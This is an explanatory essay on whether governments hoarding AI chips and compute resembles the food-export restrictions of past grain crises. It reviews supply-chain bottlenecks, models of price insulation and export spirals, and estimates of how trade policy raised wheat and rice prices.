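# National hoarding of chips and compute as a collective-action problem

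## The chips, the states that want them, and what hoarding means

National hoarding of chips and compute means governments trying to keep scarce AI hardware, or the use of it, for their own countries. The chips are accelerators, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs or Google's TPUs, which are built for the calculations needed to train and use AI. Compute is the usable computing power that accelerators provide once they are installed in a data centre with memory, networking and electricity. AI companies want more accelerators than the factories can make, and governments now want them too. Some governments buy accelerators for national use, some favour domestic buyers, and some restrict sales abroad. In the food crises of 1973–74 and 2007–08, exporters and importers of wheat and rice took comparable steps to shield their own consumers, and together they drove world prices up further. The question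 is whether hoarding chips would set off the same kind of self-reinforcing price rise.

A state can hoard hardware far more easily than it can hoard the other inputs to AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that people can easily copy data, algorithms and trained models without depriving anyone else of them. An accelerator is a physical object, so a seller can withhold it, a customs officer can count it, and whoever has it keeps it from someone else.

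### From design to data centre

The American companies Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon lead the design of accelerators. Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who makes and owns AI hardware. Chinese firms such as Huawei and Cambricon design their own accelerators. Building an accelerator takes logic wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces all three to four suppliers.

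A fabrication plant, or fab, makes logic wafers by printing circuits on silicon discs with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Each disc is then cut into logic dies, the part of an accelerator that does the arithmetic. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures other firms' designs, makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CNAS is a Washington think tank that wants the United States to keep its lead in AI. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment need the same class of wafer. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers took only about 11 percent of leading-edge logic capacity in 2024 and 2025, so for a while they could get more by outbidding phone makers. They now have less room to do so, because newer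 accelerators use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, whose lines have run at or above planned capacity since late 2025. CNAS now counts logic wafers among the tightest constraints on supply.

The memory comes from other companies, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. They make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked layers of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers and phones. HBM is mounted beside an accelerator, which needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it. A gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so every additional accelerator leaves less memory for phones and laptops.

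TSMC then joins the parts using a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places the logic die and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. This makes the connections shorter and denser than conventional packaging allows. Few other industries compete with AI firms for HBM or CoWoS. Epoch AI finds that the four designers took over 90 percent of the world's HBM supply by value in 2025, and its estimates of their share of CoWoS that year range from about 80 percent to over 90 percent.

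A finished accelerator still needs a building and a power line. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that an AI data centre draws roughly twice as much power as the chips inside it, and that chips take weeks or months to go from delivery to operation. A training cluster can require hundreds of megawatts. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that these needs are the real limit for many regions, because nobody can move compute freely to a place that lacks spare grid capacity, cooling and good connections. Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, though they rent much of it to others. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented most of the compute they use.

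The firms in the chip supply chain are based in only four jurisdictions: the United States (design and some memory), the Netherlands (lithography), Taiwan (logic and packaging), and South Korea (the rest of the memory). Most governments control no step that they could withhold from others, so they can only buy chips.

### Why supply answers slowly

A fab needs clean rooms because a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, according to remarks reproduced by SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site. TSMC had nearly 20 plants under construction in October 2026, Zheng Xutong (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Even so, the company expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to Park Ji-eun (2026) of the South Korean news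 site iNews24.

Chip supply grows slowly not only because plants take time to build, but also because makers fear building too much. The memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, and repeated gluts have left three main ones. According to CNAS, customers short of chips after the pandemic placed double orders to be sure of getting enough. Manufacturers mistook these orders for real demand and expanded, but the demand never appeared. TSMC and the main memory makers then invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as spending on AI took off. The episode also shows that hoarding can occur without government involvement. Private buyers who feared a shortage ordered more than they needed, which made the shortage look worse than it was and left makers warier of the next surge.

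Economists describe this sluggishness with elasticity, the percentage change in quantity demanded or supplied when the price changes by one percent. The supply of accelerators is inelastic in the short run, so a higher price affects who gets the existing wafers and memory but adds very little to the supply of either.

### Who wants compute, and why

Sovereign compute is compute that a state pays for or secures to use under its own jurisdiction. It is one part of "sovereign AI", a looser term that also covers models, data and sometimes regulation. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects, lists the usual motives: protecting sensitive data and assuring access for defence, attracting investment and jobs, having systems that handle local languages, and depending less on the United States or China, which together host about 90 percent of the computing power needed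 for frontier AI.

Several of these involve a fear of being cut off. Egan (2025) argues in *Global Compute and National Security* that when the United States capped chip sales to most of the world, in a rule it later withdrew, other governments learned that it was able and willing to decide who gets compute.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Four-fifths of those launched in the first half of 2026 were for infrastructure such as data centres. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) found that the number of state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025.

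Counts of projects exaggerate the demand for chips, however. One French entry in the index is a partition of 112 accelerators, while one in Abu Dhabi has more than 4,000. Ten countries account for roughly 90 percent of disclosed government investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. These figures combine announced plans with money already spent. Apart from a few large spenders, then, states are small customers in a market that five American companies dominate.

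A country that buys chips still depends on foreign suppliers. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the index, and CNAS observes that a national data centre shifts a country's dependence from American cloud companies to American chip companies. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats sovereignty as a matter of degree, ranging from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign providers.

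### Four acts that go by one name

People use "hoarding" for four kinds of conduct, which differ in how they affect the total amount of computing done worldwide. Factories can make only so many accelerators each year, so the effect of each kind depends on whether the accelerators end up running.

Hoarding, in the strict sense, means buying goods and holding them back from present use as insurance against later shortage. While an accelerator sits in a crate, the world does less computing. The owner can switch it on later but can't recover the lost time, and by then newer chips will do the same work more cheaply. The best-documented case involves memory, and mainly companies rather than states. The share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) going to buyers other than the four American designers rose to about 38 percent at the end of 2024, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* links to reports that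 Chinese firms were buying ahead of American export controls. That figure is everything Epoch AI could not assign to a known designer, so it may also include unused output and estimation error. A government can also end up with a stockpile by accident, if its accelerators arrive before it has the electricity to run them.

Buying sovereign compute and using it is a different matter. The accelerators run in a ministry's data centre instead of a cloud company's, and some other customer waits longer. This moves compute, but reduces the total in use only if the public machine is idle more of the time than a commercial one would be. That could happen if a small national user base has a cluster to itself, or if the site cannot power and cool what the state has bought.

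A domestic-priority rule is a law or official instruction that sellers serve domestic buyers before foreign ones. It also moves compute from foreign buyers to domestic ones, and reduces total compute only when the domestic buyers cannot install what they receive. Such a rule can be part of another policy. For example, the American regulation that permits sales of Nvidia's H200, an older accelerator, to China requires exporters to certify that the shipments will not divert capacity from the American market. CNAS doubts that any company could credibly certify this, since old and new accelerators draw on the same wafers, memory and packaging.

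Barring exports most resembles what grain exporters did. An export restriction is any ban, quota, tax or licence rule that reduces sales abroad, whatever its motive. An export control is a restriction that a government justifies on security grounds and aims at named destinations, buyers or uses; the American limits on chip sales to China are the main example. The barred country loses compute, but the world's total supply may not fall. When H200 sales to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia switched its TSMC capacity to its next generation of accelerators, which American firms had already ordered. Similarly, once controls had nearly closed the Chinese market, the four American designers took almost all the HBM supply.

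Redirection of this kind works only while another buyer has the money, a building and power to use the chips. It fails when a maker has finished chips designed for the barred market and has to write them off. It could also fail on a larger scale if Washington barred sales to its allies, because much of the chip trade consists of American firms equipping their own data centres abroad. CNAS warns that the shortage might then shift from chips to places to install and power them, in which case an export restriction would reduce the world's total computing as well as move it.

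### The crowd in the stadium

An act that only moves compute between countries can still leave most of them worse off. In a collective-action problem, each party gains by an act whatever the others do, yet all are worse off when all do it. The trade economists Martin and Anderson (2011), in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms*, compare grain policy to a crowd that stands up in a stadium to see better. Once everyone is up, "no one gets a better view by standing", and anyone who stayed seated would see less than before. The number of seats is the same, but everyone is less comfortable, and no one can improve matters by sitting down alone.

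Price insulation means changing trade barriers so that a rise in the world price does not fully reach buyers at home. An exporter taxes or limits sales abroad, and an importer cuts its tariff. Price transmission is the share of a world price change that reaches the domestic price, with 1 for full transmission and 0 for complete insulation. A small country acting alone can succeed, since its trade hardly affects the world price. When many countries act together, exporters supply less and importers demand more, which raises the world price further. Martin and Anderson show that if all countries change their barriers by the same proportion, domestic prices end up exactly where they would have been had nobody acted.

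The cancelling out still leaves a larger transfer of income from importers to exporters, so exporters as a group may come out ahead, provided their restrictions are moderate. The claim that "all are worse off" needs checking country by country, especially for chips, because so few countries sell them.

Whether chip hoarding is a collective-action problem depends on two questions. Does one government's purchase, priority rule or export ban leave others short enough of chips, or frightened enough, to respond in kind? If so, do most countries end up with less compute, or more expensive compute, than if all had held back?

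Grain is the natural comparison, partly because economists have measured these effects in more than one grain crisis. Demand for staple grains is also inelastic, because people must eat, so a modest shortfall can raise prices sharply. A few large exporters supply much of the trade, so a ban by any one of them affects importers everywhere. Governments also act out of fear, and in 2008 some rice exporters banned exports even though their own harvests had not failed. The supply of advanced chips is more concentrated than that of any grain, and governments' stated reasons for buying them show the same fear. The analogy is doubtful on demand, because an AI company that runs short of compute can ration its customers or train a smaller model, while a poor household that runs short of rice has much less room to adjust.

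## Models of export bans and price insulation

Martin and Anderson support their analogy of the standing crowd with a model simple enough to solve by hand. The model treats a grain such as wheat as a single product that every country can buy or sell at one world price. It assumes that the market clears, so world consumption equals world production over a year. A country's output depends on the price its farmers receive, plus a random shock such as bad weather, and its consumption depends on the price its consumers pay.

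### From a poor harvest to a world price

The model represents trade policy as a trade-barrier factor, the ratio of the domestic price to the world price. A 20 percent import tariff makes the factor 1.2. An export tax that holds the domestic price a fifth below the world price makes it 0.8, and a ban works like a tax high enough to stop exports altogether. A new export restriction and a cut in an import tariff both lower the factor, so the model can treat them as the same kind of policy change.

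At a price transmission of 0.5, a 10 percent rise in the world price reaches shoppers as 5 percent. Multiplying that 5 percent by the elasticity of demand gives the change in what they consume. Adding this up over all countries, and setting the total equal to the lost output, gives the formula:

World price change = output shock ÷ consumption-weighted average of (demand elasticity × price transmission)

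The weights are each country's share of world consumption, so a big consumer's policy counts for more than a small one's. The full version also lets farmers respond:

p = Σ Hᵢvᵢ ÷ Σ (Gᵢηᵢθᵢ − Hᵢγᵢφᵢ)

In this version, p is the percentage change in the world price. For each country i, v is the output shock, H and G are its shares of world production and consumption, η and γ are its elasticities of demand and supply, and θ and φ measure how much of a change in the world price reaches its consumers and farmers. Farmers can barely increase output in the months after a harvest fails, so Martin and Anderson set γ to zero, which removes the second half of the denominator.

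Suppose world grain output falls by 5 percent, demand has an elasticity of −0.2 everywhere, and supply cannot respond. With full transmission, the price rises by −5 ÷ (−0.2 × 1) = 25 percent. Buyers then use 0.2 × 25 = 5 percent less grain, which matches the fall in output.

If every government passes on only half of any change in the world price, the calculation becomes −5 ÷ (−0.2 × 0.5), and the world price rises by 50 percent. Each domestic price still rises by 25 percent, because people won't use 5 percent less in response to a smaller increase. The world price therefore rises until half of its increase equals 25 percent.

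The result is different if half the world, measured by consumption, insulates fully and the other half not at all. Average transmission is again one half, so the world price again rises by 50 percent. Buyers in the insulated half pay the old price and eat as much as before. Buyers in the open half face the full 50 percent increase and cut their use by 10 percent, which is 5 percent of world consumption and accounts for the whole shortfall. Insulation therefore works when only some do it, by shifting the shortfall onto those who don't, and is futile only when everyone does it to about the same extent.

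| Policy after a 5 percent fall in output | World price | Domestic price where governments insulate | Domestic price where they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody insulates | +25% | – | +25% |
| One very small country insulates fully | +25% | 0 | +25% |
| Every country transmits half | +50% | +25% | – |
| Half the world insulates fully, half not at all | +50% | 0 | +50% |
| Every country transmits 0.15 | +167% | +25% | – |

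The last row uses Martin and Anderson's figure of 85 percent, the share of a price fall that a proposed World Trade Organization (WTO) safeguard would have let importers offset with a duty. If all countries insulated that much against both price rises and falls, transmission would be 0.15. The formula divides by transmission, so every shock would move the world price 1 ÷ 0.15 = 6.7 times as far. Variance, a standard measure of volatility, averages the squares of the movements, so it would grow by a factor of 6.7 squared, or about 44. At a transmission of one half, which Martin and Anderson regard as typical for rice and wheat in the short run, the price effect doubles and the variance quadruples.

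These calculations are approximations that work best for small changes. If the elasticity is −0.2 all along the demand curve, the 5 percent shortfall raises the price in an open market by 29 percent instead of 25. At a transmission of 0.15, the same shortfall would raise the world price to more than five times its old level. The bottom row therefore shows how steep the effect is and should not be read as a forecast.

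### What the formula depends on

The elasticity is the least certain input. Martin and Minot (2022), in *The impacts of price insulation on world wheat markets*, cite a survey of published estimates that range from −0.095 to −1.6. In the example, the 5 percent shortfall would raise the price by 53 percent with the first figure and 3 percent with the second. But if demand is about equally elastic everywhere, insulation multiplies the price rise by the same factor whatever the elasticity, and half transmission doubles it.

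The simple formula leaves out stocks. Martin and Minot note that stored grain can absorb many poor harvests, so large price jumps come when stocks are already low or the shock is unusually big. In the example, if owners release grain equal to 2 percent of output, buyers have to give up only 3 percent and the price rises by 15 percent. If frightened governments instead add that amount to their stockpiles, they reduce supply as a worse harvest would, until the grain is released. Buyers then have to give up 7 percent, and the price rises by 35 percent.

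By the next season farmers can plant more. If supply then has an elasticity of 0.2, the price in an open market needs to rise by only 12.5 percent to close the same gap, because production rises while consumption falls. Insulation also weakens this supply response, because farmers subject to an export tax don't receive the high price.

Ivanic and Martin (2014), in *Implications of domestic price insulation for global food price behavior*, also find that governments' actual interventions are more complicated than passing a fixed share of world price changes through to domestic prices. *Food trade policy and food price volatility* models policymakers as balancing two aims, avoiding politically damaging changes in domestic prices and staying close to their long-run policy. Such governments would hold domestic prices down at first and let them catch up later, so the world price would overshoot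 most in the early months of a crisis.

### What exporters gain

Even when their own consumers need no protection, large grain exporters have a reason to restrict sales, because selling less abroad raises the price foreigners pay for the rest. Economists call this an improvement in the terms of trade, the price of what a country exports relative to what it imports. Martin and Anderson point out that the gain grows roughly in proportion to an export tax while the waste grows with the square of the tax, so only moderate restrictions benefit the exporter.

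Suppose the insulated half of the world consists of exporters acting together, and the open half consists of importers with no tariffs left to cut. The pre-crisis price is 100, and trade would equal 5 percent of the world's normal consumption if nobody interfered. After the bad harvest, the open-market price is 125. An export tax of 50 keeps the exporters' home price at 100 and pushes the world price to 150.

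Exporters now sell half as much grain, at a higher price. Their consumers, farmers and treasuries together gain about 5 percent of what their exports would have earned without the tax. Importers lose three times as much as exporters gain, because some grain has moved from people who would have paid 150 for it to people who value it at barely 100. Exporters gain most from a tax of about 33. They lose if the tax is above 67, and an outright ban costs them a fifth of their open-market export earnings.

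Exporters gain even more if importing governments respond. Suppose those governments match the tax with an import subsidy of 50. The world price rises to 175, the domestic price returns to 125 on both sides, and trade recovers to its original volume. Consumers everywhere are as well off as they would have been with no intervention, but the importing governments have paid the exporters an extra sum equal to 40 percent of the original import bill.

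Gouel (2014), in *Trade Policy Coordination and Food Price Volatility*, separates the motive to use market power from the wish for stable domestic prices and finds that they lead to different policies. A country using its market power taxes its trade whether it exports or imports, so an importer would raise tariffs to push down the world price. An importer seeking stability would instead cut tariffs as prices rise, which is what importers have done in food crises. Many exporters imposed complete bans, and Gouel points out that a country that exports nothing cannot profit from a better export price. The desire to protect domestic consumers therefore explains more of what governments did in grain markets than the desire to gain at other countries' expense.

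### How one restriction brings on the next

In *Food prices and the multiplier effect of trade policy*, Giordani, Rocha and Ruta (2016) use loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size, to explain why governments care so much about a price rise and so little about its effect abroad. In their model, a government leaves trade alone while the food price stays within a range its people are used to. If the price rises above that range, the government taxes exports or subsidises imports to offset the excess. If the price goes very high, it offsets only part of the excess, because offsetting all of it would distort the economy too much.

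A spiral can start in the model even if every government is small. Suppose that the governments in the example that insulate, which cover half the world, allow no rise in domestic prices. The bad harvest raises the world price by 25 percent, so they impose barriers worth 25 percent. Because their consumers then do not cut back, the world price rises by another 12.5 points. The governments add 12.5 points to their barriers, now responding to each other's barriers rather than to the harvest, and the price rises by a further 6.25 points. This continues until the price settles at 50 percent above its starting level.

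Giordani and colleagues express the total as a multiplier, 1 ÷ (1 − r), where r is the amount by which the world price rises when the insulating countries raise their barriers by one unit. When some countries insulate fully and the others not at all, r is the insulating countries' share of world consumption and average transmission is 1 − r, so this is Martin and Anderson's result seen as a sequence of moves. Here r is one half, so the multiplier is 2. If countries with three-quarters of world consumption insulated, the multiplier would be 4, and the same harvest would double the world price. If every country insulated fully, the multiplier would have no limit, because no price can balance a market in which nobody will use less.

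The same logic holds between a few big countries that watch each other. Suppose the insulating half of the example consists of two equal exporters. If only one acts, it needs a tax of 33 to hold its home price, and the world price rises by 33 percent. The other exporter's consumers then face a bigger rise than the harvest alone would have caused. For every three points that either exporter adds to its tax, the other has to add one to hold its own home price, and both taxes end up at 50. Economists call such moves strategic complements because each party's move raises the other's reward for doing the same.

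Since each response is smaller than the move that provoked it, the spiral dies out, and Giordani and colleagues prove that it has a single equilibrium. The spiral also weakens if countries differ in how high a price they will tolerate, because the more tolerant ones don't respond. To test whether governments behave this way, they examined trade measures in 77 countries from 2008 to 2011. They found that a government was more likely to act on a product when other countries' measures already covered more of the trade in it.

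A spiral of this kind is not necessarily wasteful. Giordani and colleagues note in a footnote that, in their model, a trade agreement helps only where large countries manipulate the world price. Gouel finds something similar. As long as an exporter's tax increase and an importer's tariff cut offset each other, the same people get the same grain, and money merely moves to exporters when grain is scarce and back to importers when it is plentiful.

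Both results depend on adding up gains and losses across countries, and Gouel's also assumes that countries don't mind swings in national income. A poor importer that has to find hard currency in the scarce year would mind them very much. In Gouel's account, real damage begins when one side can no longer offset the other's trade policy. Importers that have already cut their tariffs to zero and can't afford subsidies cannot offset the next export tax, and the example's open half is in that position.

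### When cheating pays and when fear does the work

A government may restrict exports because doing so benefits it whatever other governments do, or only because it expects them to restrict theirs. The two cases look the same from outside during a crisis, but they require different policies to fix.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating even if no one else cheats. Suppose each government will accept a rise of at most 10 percent in its home price, and a poor harvest alone would raise the price by 25 percent. Each government would then want to insulate its market even if all the others kept theirs open, and more so if they didn't. Importers fit this description best. Their combined tariff cuts and subsidies only raise what they pay exporters, but any importer that stopped insulating would face the full inflated world price. Exporters that receive the extra money are not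 harmed by the dilemma.

In an assurance game, each party prefers to hold back if it trusts the others to do the same. Suppose now that governments tolerate a price rise of up to 30 percent, but panic and insulate completely if they face a larger one. If none insulates, the price rises by 25 percent, and no government has reason to act. But if countries with a little more than a sixth of world consumption close their markets, for whatever reason, the rise for everyone else passes 30 percent, and one government after another follows. Once they have closed their markets, none wants to reopen alone. The same harvest can thus lead to an open market or a closed one, depending on what governments expect of each other.

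The governments in Giordani and colleagues' model lower the price only to the level they can tolerate, so fear alone cannot sustain a spiral there. A panicked exporter with a sound harvest may instead impose a sweeping ban, as some rice exporters did in 2008. That much larger response makes the second outcome possible. In an extreme case of Gouel's model, one of two countries sets a barrier high enough to end trade. The other's policy then makes no difference, so it loses nothing by closing as well, and each is content to stay closed as long as the other does.

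If fear is the cause, reassurance can be enough. Accurate figures on harvests and stocks, or a public promise by a big exporter to keep selling, would keep the market at the calm outcome. Governments would honor their promises without supervision because doing so is in their interest. The promise has to come before that sixth of the market closes.

Such promises do little in a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that knows the others will keep their markets open still gains by closing its own. An agreement therefore needs a penalty or a reward. Gouel examines whether the threat of losing future cooperation is enough, using a model in which two countries trade year after year and cooperation ends for good if either breaks the agreement. With a demand elasticity of −0.2, and high and low prices equally likely, free trade survives every shock in the simulation only if governments value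 next period's welfare at 80 percent or more of this period's. If governments are less patient, the agreement has to permit some export tax in the worst shortages, or exporters will break it.

Exporters are also harder to hold to an agreement than importers. Exporters are tempted to defect when prices are high, and importers when prices are low. Food prices are usually a little below average but occasionally leap far above it, so the strongest temptation an exporter faces is greater than an importer's. Gouel concludes that export taxes will be harder than tariffs to discipline through trade agreements.

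A single market can move from one game to the other as a shortage deepens. If the same governments, which tolerate a price rise of 30 percent, face a fall in output of 7 percent instead of 5, the open-market price rises by 35 percent. Each government then wants to insulate even if it is certain that no other will, so reassurance that would have worked in the milder shortage fails.

### Insulation as social protection

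There is a serious case for export bans, though economists mostly condemn them. In *Trade Insulation as Social Protection*, Do, Levchenko and Ravallion (2014) note that officials in British India and Ireland cited Adam Smith to argue against interfering with the grain trade during famines. Later researchers pointed out that when incomes in a stricken region collapse, traders can export its food to richer markets while people there starve. Do and colleagues ask what a government in that position should do if it had every policy tool, and then what it should do with the few it has.

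In the model, some households sell food and gain when it is expensive, while others, generally poorer, buy it and lose. Before anyone knows whether a crisis will come, both groups would benefit from an insurance agreement in which sellers pay buyers in a crisis and buyers pay sellers in normal times. Without courts or a welfare system to enforce it, the agreement fails because farmers can sell abroad at the high price instead of paying buyers. An export restriction enforces the sellers' side of the agreement in a crisis by keeping food in the country and holding down its price there.

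Do and colleagues add that a perfect welfare system would hurt foreigners too. Poor households spend a larger share of any extra money on food than rich households do, so moving money from rich to poor raises national demand for food, leaves less for export and pushes up the world price. When several countries do this at once, their policies reinforce each other, as export taxes do. They conclude that economists are wrong to treat trade restrictions as the root of the problem, and that a rule against them might expose the poor to price swings without stabilizing the market.

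Cash transfers would raise the world price less than insulation does, by an amount that depends on how much of the food the poor eat. Suppose the poor eat 30 percent of the grain in every country, and half the world decides to protect them completely. If those countries use cash, the protected poor eat as before, everyone else cuts back, and the world price rises by about 29 percent, compared with 25 percent if nobody had acted. If they insulate their markets instead, the price rises by 50 percent, because an export tax also keeps grain cheap for better-off people who don't need the help. Do and colleagues find that this extra cost to foreigners disappears in the limiting case where the poor spend everything on food and the rich spend nothing on it. Their defence of insulation is therefore stronger in a famine than in an ordinary price spike.

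Price insulation is least effective when every government uses it. If all governments insulate to the same degree, domestic prices rise by the full 25 percent and the poor get no protection. If they all give the poor cash instead, the world price rises by 36 percent, but the poor eat as much as before and the rest of the population, who can bear the shortage, cut their consumption by 7 percent.

In *Comment on "Trade Insulation as Social Protection"*, published alongside the chapter, the agricultural economist Trostle (2014) doubts that export restrictions amount to insurance. Food prices have spiked about once every seven years. Under an insurance contract, consumers would pay farmers during the six years between spikes, but it isn't clear that trade insulation returns any money to farmers. Do and colleagues suggest that farm subsidies in normal years could serve as these payments, but a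 government has to choose to pay them.

Trostle also objects that the model ignores future harvests. Most past spikes ended because high prices led farmers to plant more land, and an export restriction takes that incentive away from the farmers best placed to respond. Do and colleagues' ideal transfers would also weaken the incentive, because they take money from farmers when prices are high. Trostle would prefer crop insurance for farmers and targeted subsidies for poor consumers. Anderson and Ivanic likewise argue that conditional cash transfers can now protect the poor far more efficiently and fairly than changes to trade barriers.

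All these alternatives need an administration that can find poor households and pay them quickly. Trostle concedes that border measures are simpler to run, which helps explain why governments use them. The defence therefore holds best for a poor exporting country with no working payment system, in the first months of a severe shortage. It does not extend to rich countries that could send money instead. Poor people in other countries also bear part of the cost. In Do and colleagues' model, as more countries protect their consumers and the world price rises, poor households in exporting countries end up better off and those in importing countries become even worse off.

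## Measured price effects of trade policy in food crises

Economists have estimated how much governments raised world grain prices by shielding their own consumers in 1973–74, 2006–08 and 2020–22. Changes in trade barriers raised the world price of wheat by about 40 percent in each crisis, and raised the price of rice even more in the first two. The published estimates appear to vary more widely than this because researchers have divided up the price rises in different ways. Most of the estimates also infer policy from the gap between domestic and world prices, which has other causes too.

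### Dividing up the price rise of 2005–08

Martin and Anderson estimated each country's trade-barrier factor from the price its farmers received and the price at the border, rather than by counting export bans or tariff cuts. They knew of no earlier attempt to add up the effect of trade policy across countries. Weighted by consumption, the factor for rice averaged 1.33 in 2005, so domestic prices were a third above the world price. It fell to 1.15 by 2007 and 0.72 in 2008, a 46 percent drop from 2005, while the world price of rice rose by 127 percent.

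Under their formula, if supply cannot respond and demand is equally elastic everywhere, a 46 percent fall in the average factor raises the world price by 46 percent. The price ended at 2.27 times its starting level, and 2.27 ÷ 1.46 is 1.555, so everything else, such as bad weather, low stocks and speculation, must have raised it by 55.5 percent. The policy share is 46 ÷ (46 + 55.5), or about 45 percent. For wheat, the factor fell 28 percent, from 1.19 to 0.86, while the price rose 114 percent. Since 2.14 ÷ 1.28 is 1.67, other causes raised the wheat price by 67 percent, and the policy share is 28 ÷ (28 + 67), or 29 percent.

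The first step in this calculation is accurate only for small changes. If every country's factor falls by 46 percent, the world price has to rise by 85 percent to return domestic prices to their old level, because 0.54 × 1.85 = 1. Martin and Anderson did not redo the split this way, but it can be redone with their data. The rice price increase is then the product of two multiples, 1.85 for policy and 1.23 for everything else. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and policy's share of that sum is 0.61 ÷ 0.82, or 75 percent. For wheat, the multiples are 1.38 for policy and 1.55 for everything else, and policy's share is 43 percent.

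The share of the rice price increase attributed to trade policy depends partly on how it is calculated. The price rose by 127 percent. If barriers had not changed, it would have risen by 23 percent, so one could attribute 104 of the 127 points, or 82 percent, to policy. If only the barriers had changed, it would have risen by 85 percent, which is 67 percent of the total. The two methods differ because 19 points of the increase arose only from the combination of barrier changes and other causes, and no calculation can assign those points to one or the other. The price rice would have reached without the barrier changes is therefore more informative than any percentage share.

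### Who was shielded

Martin and Anderson's data also allow a rough check of whether insulation kept grain cheap at home. Multiplying the rise in the world price by the change in a region's barrier factor gives the change in its domestic price, in dollars. The table compares these results, which Martin and Anderson did not publish, with the rise every region would have faced if no barrier had changed.

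| Rise in domestic price, 2005–08 | Rice | Wheat |
|---|---|---|
| Any region, if no barrier had changed | 23% | 55% |
| Developing Asia | 21% | 24% |
| Latin America | 29% | 76% |
| High-income countries | 42% | 84% |
| Africa | 61% | 101% |

Asian governments kept the rise in wheat prices for their consumers to less than half of what it would have been in an open market, while buyers everywhere else faced a larger increase. Martin and Anderson also find, from price indexes, that Asia held back wheat prices much more than Africa or Latin America did.

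The same governments gained almost nothing from their barriers on rice. Asia eats most of the world's rice, so their barriers largely offset one another. Their domestic prices rose by 21 percent, compared with 23 percent without the barriers.

Anderson and Nelgen (2012), in *Trade Barrier Volatility and Agricultural Price Stabilization*, studied price distortions in 75 countries and found that importing and exporting countries responded equally strongly to price spikes. Each group's response therefore made it harder for the other to stabilize domestic prices.

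### Rich countries in 1973–74 and 2008

Governments changed their barriers even more in the earlier crisis. Between 1972 and 1974, the average factor fell from 1.30 to 0.54 for rice and from 1.15 to 0.81 for wheat. By the same calculation, those changes alone would have multiplied the world price of rice by 2.4 and the price of wheat by 1.4.

Rich countries insulated their markets about as heavily as poor countries did in those years. Their factor fell by 59 percent for rice and 28 percent for wheat. Across all farm products, they cut import duties and export subsidies but hardly restricted exports. In 2005–08 their wheat factor fell by only 14 percent, compared with 36 percent in developing countries.

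Their rice factor still fell by 37 percent in 2005–08, but this doesn't show that they insulated. If the 2005 world price is set at 100, their domestic price rose from 335 in 2005 to about 477 in 2008, while the world price rose to 227. The domestic price therefore rose slightly more in absolute terms. A fixed tariff per tonne produces this pattern without any change of policy, because it is a smaller percentage of a higher price.

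This restraint helped the wheat market a little and the rice market hardly at all, since countries outside the developing group ate 27 percent of the world's wheat but only 3 percent of its rice. If rich countries had cut their wheat barriers as deeply as in 1972–74, the world wheat price in 2008 would have been about 5 percent higher. Martin and Minot attribute much of the change to the trade agreement that created the WTO in 1995, which outlawed Europe's variable import levies. Martin and Anderson are more cautious and want evidence from more products before deciding how much the rules achieved.

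### Wheat from 2020 to 2022

Martin and Minot applied the same accounting to the wheat price surge during the pandemic and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They used monthly prices, wholesale where possible, for 38 countries and regions that consume 92 percent of the world's wheat. Between early 2020 and the peak in April and May 2022, the world price rose by 96 percent and the average domestic price by 40 percent. Those domestic increases were enough to balance supply and demand, so if the gaps between domestic and world prices had not changed, the world price would also have risen by 40 percent.

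They measured every change in logarithms and found that insulation accounts for half of the increase. The comparable figure for wheat in 2005–08 is 43 percent, not the 29 percent that Martin and Anderson published. The table uses the logarithmic measure for all three crises.

| Crisis | Fall in average barrier factor | Rise in world price | Rise if barriers had not changed | Multiplier from barrier changes | Policy share (logarithms) |
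|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice, 1972–74 | 58% | – | – | 2.4 | – |
| Wheat, 1972–74 | 30% | – | – | 1.4 | – |
| Rice, 2005–08 | 46% | 127% | 23% | 1.85 | 75% |
| Wheat, 2005–08 | 28% | 114% | 55% | 1.4 | 43% |
| Wheat, 2020–22 | 29% | 96% | 40% | 1.4 | 50% |

The comparison is still imperfect because the first four rows use annual averages, which smooth out price spikes, while the last row covers the period up to the peak months.

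Insulation mattered most after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Between early 2022 and the peak, domestic prices rose by 12 percent on average, while the world price rose by about 30 percent. The forecast loss of Ukrainian exports equaled 1.2 percent of world wheat production. Even with the least elastic demand in the published estimates, that loss would have raised the world price by only about 13 percent. Uncertainty about Russian exports may explain part of the remaining increase.

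Insulation also made the world price fall faster. From the peak to July 2022, domestic prices fell by about 8 percent and the world price by 23 percent. Governments that had held domestic prices down while the world price rose had little of the decline to pass on.

India accounted for about 40 percent of the total insulation effect and China for about 20 percent, although China consumes more wheat. Chinese prices rose slowly with the world price, while Indian prices drifted down for most of the period. No rich country contributed much.

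### Whether restrictions bring on more restrictions

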